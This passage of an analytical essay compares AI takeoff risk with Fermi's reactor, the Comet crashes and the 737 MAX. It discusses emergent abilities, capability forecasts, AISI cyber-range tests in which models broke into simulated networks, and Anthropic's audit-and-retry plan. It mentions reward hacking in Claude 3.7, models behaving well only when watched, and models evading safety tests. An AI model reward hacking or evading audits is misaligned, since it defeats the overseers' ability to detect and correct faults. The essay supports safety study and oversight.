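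The atmosphere calculation held and the one for Bravo failed, perhaps partly because they had different purposes. The Bravo designers needed to predict how much energy their bomb would release, so leaving out a reaction made their figure too low. The atmosphere team only had to show that burning could not sustain itself. Where they had no measurements, they could assume that nitrogen reacted about as easily as it possibly could, so most mistakes would have made the danger look larger than it was. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on the same method in proposing a world model that includes too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

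This method still depends on knowing which processes to consider. If the physicists had missed some other way for the atmosphere to burn, their caution about nitrogen would not have helped. Their success is also weaker evidence for theory than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a failure.

### What Fermi could measure and AI developers cannot

Fermi had a quantity that fell to zero at the threshold, a theory that explained why, and a way to measure it in piles too small to be dangerous. AI developers can forecast some features of a large model from smaller ones, but they mostly measure what a model can do, which is closer to the heat from Fermi's pile than to its *k*. No known test score marks the point at which AI becomes able to sustain its own improvement.

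For AI, the missing number *k* would be roughly the size of the further improvement that each improvement leads to without more human work, divided by the size of the original improvement. Successive improvements would add up in the same way as generations of neutrons, so *k* would be 0.5 if AI doubled the pace of research and 0.9 if it multiplied the pace by ten. Several groups have tried to measure how quickly AI research compounds. But to get *k* from such a measurement, they would have to separate AI's effects from those of extra researchers and computer chips, and assume that *k* stays the same from one round to the next.

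Pesce thinks people can still learn something useful by watching how long AI takes to double in ability. A constant doubling time means growth is exponential, and a shrinking one means growth is faster than exponential. Similarly, the pile's doubling time shows how far *k* is above 1. But AI's doubling time gives a warning only once growth is under way, and growth in spending could produce the same pattern even if AI could not sustain its own improvement. Fermi also knew how much room he had before prompt criticality, whereas nobody knows how short AI's doubling time could become before people lost control.

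Crossing the first threshold may not be a disaster. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes "criticality" in AI as the moment when a model can train a stronger successor without human help, and that successor can do the same, after which the process does not stop. Fermi's reaction also sustained itself, but a single strip of cadmium was enough to stop it, and delayed neutrons slowed the reaction's growth enough to give him time to use one.

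Pesce argues that AI development has its own delays. Training a new generation of models takes months, building a chip factory takes three or four years, and some steps need human approval. These delays may keep the process slow enough for institutions to respond even if AI begins to sustain its own improvement. But companies can shorten many of them, unlike the delay in uranium, which is a fixed property of the nucleus. Pesce points out that researchers are already working on systems that improve while in use, without waiting for another training run, and that a company that skips human approval can move faster than its rivals.

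## Learning from crashes: the de Havilland Comet and aviation safety

Commercial aviation is the strongest historical case for the engineering-first position. Early jet airliners crashed often, engineers studied the wreckage and changed the next aircraft, and flying became extremely safe. The best-documented example is the Comet, the first jet airliner, which passed unusually thorough tests and then broke up in the air twice in three months.

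### How the Comet passed its tests

The British company de Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946. Jet engines made economic sense only above about 35,000 feet, twice the height at which other airliners flew. Passengers cannot breathe the air there, so the cabin had to be kept at 8.25 pounds per square inch above the outside pressure, a difference about 50% greater than in other airliners. The cabin's metal skin stretched a little on each flight and relaxed on landing. Metal can crack under a load that is applied and removed thousands of times, even if it easily bears a larger steady load. Engineers call this fatigue.

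The court of inquiry's report, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), describes de Havilland's tests of the Comet's cabin. British rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed for more than that, and tested two large sections of cabin at double pressure. The company and its regulator, the Air Registration Board, believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would never fail from fatigue in service. The Comet carried its first paying passengers on 2 May 1952.

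Engineers began to doubt this belief in the middle of 1952. The following year de Havilland repeatedly applied the working pressure to the front test section, and the skin cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles. The company wanted a Comet to last about 10,000 flights, and none had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

### Two crashes

On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba while climbing after take-off from Rome, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights at once, and a committee of engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Board listed everything that might have gone wrong. They thought fire was the most likely cause. They worried about fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin, because a test section of the cabin had withstood 18,000 pressure cycles. Workers modified the aircraft to cover, in the words of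 the Board's chairman, "every possibility that imagination has suggested", and flights resumed on 23 March.

Sixteen days later a second Comet, G-ALYY, crashed near Naples with 21 people on board. Like the first, it had taken off from Rome, and it failed at about the same height and after about the same time in the air. BOAC grounded its Comets again, and within four days the government withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness.

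Although the first failure was obvious, nobody could see its cause. The engineers fixed the wrong things even though they had followed the cycle of iterative design.

### The whole aircraft in a tank

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state research centre that had played no part in designing the cabin. Its engineers built a water tank around the fuselage of a third Comet, G-ALYU. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. They used water because it hardly compresses, so the cabin would split without much violence. If they had used air, the cabin would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

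G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more in the tank, its cabin split open at the corner of a window.

| Cabin | Highest earlier pressure (pounds per square inch) | Pressure cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 16.5 | 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 11 | 3,060 |
| G-ALYP, near Elba | 11 | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 11 | 900 |

The Board's chief technical officer was not fully convinced, because he thought it improbable that two cabins would fail at around 1,000 flights if a typical one lasted 3,000. The investigators answered that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ by a factor of nine or more, and the lives of these three cabins differed by a factor of just over three.

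The wreckage provided independent evidence. Navy ships searched the seabed with television cameras, which FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes as their first use underwater, and by the end of August salvage crews had raised about 70% of G-ALYP. Scratches and paint marks on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had struck them while they were still attached, so the cabin had burst before the wings broke off. An Italian fishing boat then brought up a piece of the roof with signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole, at the corner of a window that covered a radio aerial. The wreck from the second crash, near Naples, lay too deep to salvage, and Hansard (1955) records that the court concluded only that this crash might have had the same cause.

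### Why 18,000 cycles meant so little

De Havilland had estimated the stress near the window corners at 28,000 pounds per square inch, averaged over two or three inches of skin. The investigators' measurements implied about 43,000 at the edge, roughly two-thirds of what the metal could bear. De Havilland objected that its test section had survived double pressure, which by the investigators' figure would have produced 86,000 pounds per square inch, enough to tear the section apart.

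But metal can stretch before it tears. At double pressure, the small areas under most stress had stretched permanently while the skin around them had not. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin squeezed those areas. Each later cycle had to overcome that squeeze before it could stretch them, so the peak stress was lower than in a new cabin. The strength test had therefore made the section more resistant to fatigue than the Comets in service, which had never been taken to double pressure. De Havilland then used the same section for its fatigue test.

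The court's technical advisers thought this was at least part of the explanation. The test section also had a stiff wall close to the windows, which may have changed the stresses there. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because even if the section happened to be nine times as durable as the weakest Comet, the weakest would still have lasted 2,000 flights, well over the number made by either aircraft that crashed. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the overload might have lengthened the section's life, but thought 18,000 cycles was enough to allow for that.

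This is the problem Yudkowsky described with his barrel. The 18,000 successes were real, but they came from a different barrel.

A rough calculation might have shown that the corners of the Comet's windows needed a closer look, much as a short one would have saved Ariane 5. Metallurgists had studied fatigue for more than a century. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the Crown's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing *No Highway*, a Nevil Shute novel in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. Methods of calculating the stress around a window also existed, and the investigators used them to check their measurements. De Havilland had not trusted such calculations to give a precise answer and had relied on tests instead. The court considered this good practice at the time and blamed nobody.

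### From accidents to rules

The investigators were independent of the manufacturer, and the court published its findings, so every other company could use them. The Board announced that it would test complete cabins in tanks and require makers of new types to supply at least two airframes, one to test for strength and one for fatigue. De Havilland had made the mistake of using one specimen for both. The company planned to thicken the skin and redesign the windows.

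De Havilland lost its lead while learning these lessons. According to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*, finding and fixing the problem took four years, by which time the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 dominated the market. A company that expects to lose its lead this way has a reason to keep its aircraft flying, so someone else needs the power to ground them.

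Aviation later found ways to learn without waiting for a crash. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman) describes the spread of confidential reporting and "just culture", in which staff can admit honest mistakes without fear of punishment. An international treaty also requires governments to investigate accidents and report on them, but IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that they had completed reports as required for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023.

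Fatal accidents have still become much rarer. Werfelman cites Boeing figures showing more than 35 fatal accidents per million jet departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 0.09 per million flights, or one in about 11 million. That figure excludes the June 2025 Air India crash, whose cause investigators had not yet established; including it raises the rate to about 0.11. IATA, which also counts turboprops, recorded eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Its five-year average is one in 5.6 million flights, compared with one in 3.5 million a decade earlier.

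Airbus also compares four generations of jet, using ten-year averages:

| In service from | Examples | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Comet, Boeing 707 | First jets | 2.45 |
| 1964 | Boeing 727, DC-9 | Better autopilots | 1.11 |
| 1980 | Boeing 757, 737 MAX | Electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 1988 | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

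Specific remedies appear to have reduced the kinds of accident they targeted. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer in third-generation aircraft than in the second generation, and loss of control in flight was 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third. Airbus sells most fourth-generation aircraft, so it has an interest in crediting the technology. Training, regulation and air traffic control also improved over the same years, and the figures do not show how much each contributed.

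### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairman of AMI Labs, expects AI to become safe in the same way. In a post quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had built a turbojet. He expects "a process of iterative refinement" and says that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but will not wipe out humanity.

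In the Time interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". He argues that it's easy to imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up but much harder to design one that doesn't, which takes engineers who know the machine. He agrees that filling the first transatlantic jet with a thousand people without testing it would have been stupid.

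Engineers built jets without a complete theory of jet safety, but they did have theories of the parts, such as how metal carries a load and how gases behave in an engine. When a Comet cabin burst in a test tank, those theories let them work out what to change in future aircraft. AI developers can observe failures just as carefully, but they have much less theory for predicting which other systems will fail in the same way.

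LeCun's argument about timing has also become less convincing. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that he considers language models uncontrollable but too weak to be a threat, yet they already do skilled work such as programming. He places his hopes in a different design. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make them safe by construction. This view is closer to the theory-first position than his turbojet analogy suggests.

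### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Aircraft clearly meet the first of the three conditions for iterative design, visible faults, because people notice when an airliner goes missing. An AI system could give subtly bad advice, or behave well only when it is being watched, without anyone noticing.

Society as a whole also survives failures in aviation. A crash kills the people on board and sometimes others on the ground, but the engineers, the regulators and the rest of the fleet survive. The total is still large, with more than 31,000 deaths since 1959 according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Accidents also do not spread. A fatigue crack grows faster as it gets longer, but a crack in one Comet could not start one in another. Regulators could also ground every Comet by withdrawing one certificate, whereas nobody can stop every copy of an AI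 model once people have downloaded it.

Lessons from one airliner usually carry over to the next because most new airliners resemble the last ones. Lessons about windows and metal skin, for example, remain useful for decades. The Comet was an exception. Its designers knew they were going beyond previous experience, and their old rule about double pressure failed when they did. Aviation recovered because the failure was survivable, but the theory-first side doubts that a failure at the equivalent step in AI would be.

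### The 737 MAX

Even when all three conditions hold, people have to act on what they learn. Boeing rushed the development of the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training and left the software out of the pilots' manual.

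In October 2018 a false reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. Unlike after Elba, the authorities soon had a good idea of the cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

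The grounding worked. Boeing lists no further 737 MAX destroyed in an accident up to the end of 2025. But it came too late to prevent the second crash, even though the industry had decades of practice and its regulator had the power to act. AI companies are under at least as much competitive pressure, and their regulators have far less experience.

### The reply that AI failures have been bounded too

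Supporters of the engineering-first position can answer that AI has so far behaved much more like aviation than like a runaway chain reaction. Even the AI models that broke into real companies' systems during safety tests in 2026 did limited damage, and developers could study what had happened. On this view, developers should build the institutions aviation has, including independent investigators and published reports, while failures are small.

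That is good advice whichever side is right about takeoff, but it is weaker as a forecast, because a record of bounded failures is evidence only about the systems that produced it. In the summer of 1953, no Comet cabin had failed from fatigue in service, but none had made more than about 800 flights. The investigators later found the danger by ageing a whole aircraft in the tank faster than any Comet could age in service. De Havilland could have run the same test before the crashes, with no passengers on board. An equivalent test for AI would have to use a system more capable than any in public use, and the developers would need to be sure they could contain it.

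## Do larger language models gain abilities nobody predicted?

Developers need some idea of what a more capable AI model will be able to do before they run it if they are to test it as safely as investigators tested the Comet's cabin. This matters most if a larger training run could start a takeoff by itself. Developers have trained many generations of language models, which provide direct evidence of how well people can forecast what the next one can do.

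### What scaling laws predict

A language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next in a text. If it gives the actual next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3. As developers use more parameters, data and computation, the average loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, which researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude. A simple version is *L* = (*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>, where *L* is the average loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is a small negative number. If α were −0.1, every tenfold increase in *N* would cut the loss by about 21%, for example from 3.0 to 2.4. Developers can fit the curve to small models and use it to estimate the loss of a larger one before they build it.

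But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show which tasks a model will be able to do. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving the right answers a probability of 10% to giving them 100%, its average loss falls by only 2.3 millionths. The model has learned to add, but the drop is far too small to see on the loss curve.

### The abilities that appeared with size

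In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They called them emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" relied mostly on other people's published results. It took families of models that differed mainly in size, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and plotted each model's score on a task against the computation used to train it. Usually the model saw a few solved examples and then a new question, with no extra training. An ability counted as emergent if small models did no better than guessing but models above a certain size did much better.

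| Task | Model family | Parameters when scores jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

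Experts had already misjudged the last task. GPT-3 failed it even at full size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's largest PaLM model later succeeded without the changes they had proposed. It was trained with about ten times as much computation as a smaller PaLM that had failed.

The models in a family are often far apart in size, which makes it hard to tell how sudden a jump in ability was. Two of the PaLM models, for example, had 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Ability could have risen steadily between those sizes and still looked like a jump on a chart.

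The sizes in the table also depend on the models as well as the tasks. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. Researchers first found that training models on written instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar results with 11 billion. Limiting model size would therefore not have limited ability for long.

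Wei and colleagues checked the models' loss for early signs of the jumps in score. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were no better than guessing, but the researchers could not use this improvement to predict when the scores would jump.

### How scoring can create a jump

A year later, the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way people scored the answers.

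Suppose a task has 10 steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If testers give credit only when every step is right, the model's score is *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

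When a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% hardly changes its score on the whole task. Going from 80% to 95% is a smaller gain on each step, but it raises the score from 11% to 60%. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets half the steps right would probably score zero on 100 questions, and testers would conclude that it could not do the task at all.

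Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A model might give the right answer a probability of 34% and a tempting wrong one 36%, and so get no credit. If a slightly larger model reverses those numbers, it gets full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, treating a benchmark as a count of how often a hidden, continuous score passes a threshold.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using 2-digit multiplication and 4-digit addition. Performance jumped with model size when they marked each answer right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they counted how many symbols they would have to change to correct it. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model did better than chance under the right-or-wrong marking.

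Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that produced many of the reported cases. Two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had catalogued there. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probability it gave to each option, its jumps in performance disappeared. They also deliberately produced a jump in small networks that copied images. The copying error fell steadily as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

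Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's claim is weaker and leaves open the possibility that some abilities do emerge abruptly in language models.

Later research found that some sudden jumps remain even when models are scored with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models this way on two sets of exam questions, and performance still turned sharply upwards once the training loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produced, changed abruptly together. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that scoring explains some of the reported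 jumps but not all, and that researchers still cannot say which jumps reflect a real change in how a model works.

### Knowing when the whole task will succeed

For safety, it may not matter much whether a jump is real in this sense. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's reply to the critique that for an ability such as arithmetic, only the right answer counts. The same is true of many dangerous abilities, such as stealing a company's data, where an attacker who completes nine of the ten necessary steps still doesn't have the data.

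Partial credit can still help with forecasting. If a model's error rate per step has halved from 20% to 10% to 5% over three generations, a tester might expect 2.5% from the next one, which gives it about a 78% chance of getting every step of a ten-step task right. But this works only if the tester has already thought of the task, can score its steps separately and knows how many there are. The steps must also be roughly independent, which they often aren't, because models sometimes correct earlier mistakes and one mistake can ruin everything after it.

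Forecasts for long tasks are much more sensitive to small errors in predicted accuracy per step. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets 98% of steps right would finish 13% of the time, and one that gets 99% right would finish 37% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the predicted accuracy per step would therefore change the forecast for the whole task by a factor of almost three.

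Unlike Fermi, AI developers have no theory of which value of a smooth measure marks a dangerous threshold. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, objected that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict when a score will suddenly improve, and that the abilities are therefore still unpredictable.

### Forecasting the average

People can forecast AI progress better by averaging over many tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

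In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. Extending that trend from o1-mini's 137 points in September 2024 gives 167 for November 2026, and extending it from o3's 147 points in April 2025 gives 169. Claude Fable 5.2 set the actual record that month with 174 points, which is five to seven points above the trend and four to six months ahead of it.

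This is quite a good forecast for two years, but an earlier one would have done much worse. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards. Extending the older trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given about 149 points in November 2026, which is 25 too few. The pace changed roughly when developers started to rely more on reinforcement learning and reasoning. A trend in the average seems to hold until developers find a better method, and the trend doesn't show when they will.

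Even someone who forecast the index perfectly would not know which abilities a new model would have. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes an announcement in which Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 was much better than earlier models at controlling physical robots, including on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do. On one simulated test, it beat most of the AI systems built specifically for robots. This improvement was welcome and continued a trend in Claude models, but nobody could have predicted it from an index score of 174.

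### Forecasting the ability to hack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has an unusually clear record of forecasts about one dangerous ability, hacking. It gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the task length, measured in expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

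In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would multiply it by 5.9. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

AISI says that its fitted curve is not a prediction, and the measurements are rough. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models solved almost all of them, so AISI could not tell how much further their ability went. AISI had also capped how much text the models could process on each task, and without the cap they succeeded too often for it to calculate a task length.

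AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. This fits the Stanford explanation, since a moderate increase in the average number of steps completed took the success rate from zero to 30%.

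A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second network that no model had completed before. Developers who test a model once and then continue to train it may therefore miss an important change, even if they don't release the result under a new name.

### The network that no 2026 model was expected to beat

AISI spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network belonged to a fictional company doing secret commercial research and had separate areas for office work, administration and research. Its designers had not planted any route for an attacker to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain an administrator's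 credential from the research area.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two newer models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 11 successes out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one more run cut short by a technical fault, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes do not prove that it would always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty. But the change from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

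Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had compared two of the same models on tests with many separate challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found large gains, but nothing close to a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
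| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

The Zero Energy result therefore looks like a large but ordinary improvement that was enough for the models to meet whatever that network required. The improvement may not have come from model size, because developers also change their data and training methods between generations. Even with all of Irregular's scores in advance, nobody could have used a score of 59% on one test to forecast the result of another.

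The test was easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. The network was small and had none of the cloud services most companies use, and one important Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

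The router mistake may explain part of AISI's failed prediction, since AISI was presumably predicting results on the network it thought it had built. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the range too, and the Astra models invented techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* adds that hacking ability had exceeded AISI's forecasts during 2026 even though AISI kept raising them. Models did better than both trends and the one prediction, but three cases are too few to give a meaningful hit rate.

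A company that planned its defences around AISI's original prediction would have much less time to prepare than it thought. The National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, citing AISI, said that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the best ones. He expected them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

### Could a larger training run be enough?

In September 2021, Tallinn and Yudkowsky discussed whether scaling alone could start a takeoff. Tallinn was commenting on a debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. Tallinn understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI close enough to general intelligence would inevitably improve catastrophically, and that this could happen through AI improving itself or through researchers just turning up the settings of a machine-learning experiment.

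Yudkowsky replied that this combined two claims. He was confident that an AI well above the level of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann could make itself superintelligent, and he thought a less capable one might too. He was less sure that ability would rise sharply before that point just because developers trained a model for longer or on more computers. Both could happen at about the same time, but neither required the other.

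They settled on comparing AI progress to a slide that leads to an edge, with a fall beyond it. On the slide, a model becomes more capable because developers scale it up, and past the edge it can improve itself. Yudkowsky's theory predicted that a long enough slide must reach the edge, and that the methods that scaled most easily were the most likely to get there, but it did not predict how fast the slide would be. Tallinn thought there was a limit to how sharp the edge could be, because human genes seemed to have ended up right beside it.

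Yudkowsky also admitted that deep learning had scaled and generalised earlier and faster in the 2010s than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He took this as a warning that reality could be more extreme than his theory required. It is also a reason to be cautious about the theory, which did not predict the most important development in the field.

Scaling laws, Epoch's index and AISI's tests all measure gradual improvement in average performance. That average has stayed within a few months of its recent trend, which is evidence against the idea that the results of every increase in scale are unpredictable. These measures are also evidence against relying on forecasts to say when a particular danger will arrive. No increase in scale so far has produced a takeoff, even when it gave models abilities nobody had expected.

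One reason is that a training run does not normally cause the next one. When it ends, the model's parameters stay the same until developers decide to train it further, and people have to pay for the computers. An unexpected ability is therefore more like the fault in the Comet than the neutrons in Fermi's pile, because it can do harm but does not multiply by itself. This protection weakens as AI systems help build their successors.

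Yudkowsky could answer that no model has yet reached the point where takeoff begins. This is harder to maintain than it was in 2021, because Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and in some fields models now do work that would have impressed von Neumann. But their abilities are uneven, so a model can be brilliant at physics and still be unable to run a research programme on itself. Years of safe incremental progress are poor evidence about where it leads, for the same reason that Ariane 4's flights were poor evidence about Ariane 5.

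Developers can still reduce the harm from a wrong prediction. They can take smaller steps in scale, test a model several times during training, and score partial progress so that they notice a rise from 16 steps to 22 before a model completes all 32. They also have to contain the model during testing in case it is more capable than they expect. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet, so when AISI's prediction failed, the models broke into only a simulated network.

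## Correcting AI models after faults appear, and whether the lessons carry over

AI developers cannot foresee everything a new model will do, so they rely on noticing and correcting its faults. OpenAI says it learns about safety from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles".

OpenAI may restrict some future models by testing them in secure settings, giving only trusted users access, or releasing tools that a model has built but not the model itself. These precautions limit the harm a fault can do, but they also reduce the number of people who might discover it.

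### Anthropic's bumpers plan

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described a more detailed plan in 2025 in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*. The name comes from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman was writing about early AGI, meaning systems roughly as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. The plan has seven steps:

1. Start with a model that has learned to predict text.
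2. Train it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
3. Audit it at several points during that training, using many methods at once. Auditors might examine the network's internal activity, question the model outside its usual role as an assistant, or try to provoke bad behaviour.
4. If they find a sign of misalignment, quickly look for the cause, for example by reading training logs or testing earlier versions of the model.
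5. Rewind the training as far as necessary and try again with the cause removed.
6. Repeat until the audits find nothing. If the same failure keeps coming back, change the plan.
7. Release the model gradually and keep monitoring it, returning to step 4 if a serious warning sign appears.

Anthropic had already done something similar on a small scale. Its researchers found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were reward hacking on programming tasks, and they changed the training, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

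Bowman's case depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the loop will probably end after fairly few attempts, with a model that no longer shows warning signs. The second is that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Bowman is not certain of either, but expects companies to build human-level systems before anyone can reliably predict whether an attempt at alignment will work.

Bowman concedes some practical weaknesses. Testers cannot always tell a model's mistakes from deliberate bad conduct, so a warning sign may be ambiguous. Each retry may waste expensive training, and competition may leave time for only a few. Other weaknesses appear as models pass human level. Existing training methods may stop producing aligned models, and a model that understands AI safety better than its testers may evade their tests in ways no person would think of. Bowman hopes that aligned human-level systems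 will be doing much of the safety research by then, so the plan covers only the beginning of a takeoff.

### How many retries can the tests stand?

Bowman also concedes that the loop can weaken the tests. Each time developers find a fault, change the training and try again, they slightly favour faulty models that the tests cannot catch. Bowman thinks a company with many different, excellent tests could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times, but that a handful of repeats could be too many for a company with only two or three tests and some bad luck.

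A simple model shows how the number of tests affects the risk of ending up with a misaligned model. Let *a* be the chance that a training attempt produces an aligned model, and *s* the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. Suppose aligned models always pass, and developers keep making fresh attempts until a model passes. The chance that this model is misaligned is (1 − *a*)*s* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*). The table assumes that each test misses one misaligned model in ten and that the tests fail independently, so two tests together miss 1% of misaligned models and six miss one in a million.

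| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | Accepted model is misaligned, two tests | Accepted model is misaligned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.1% |

Developers do not know which row applies to them, but a long run of failed attempts suggests one of the lower ones. With two tests, a pass is weaker evidence in those rows than in the higher ones.

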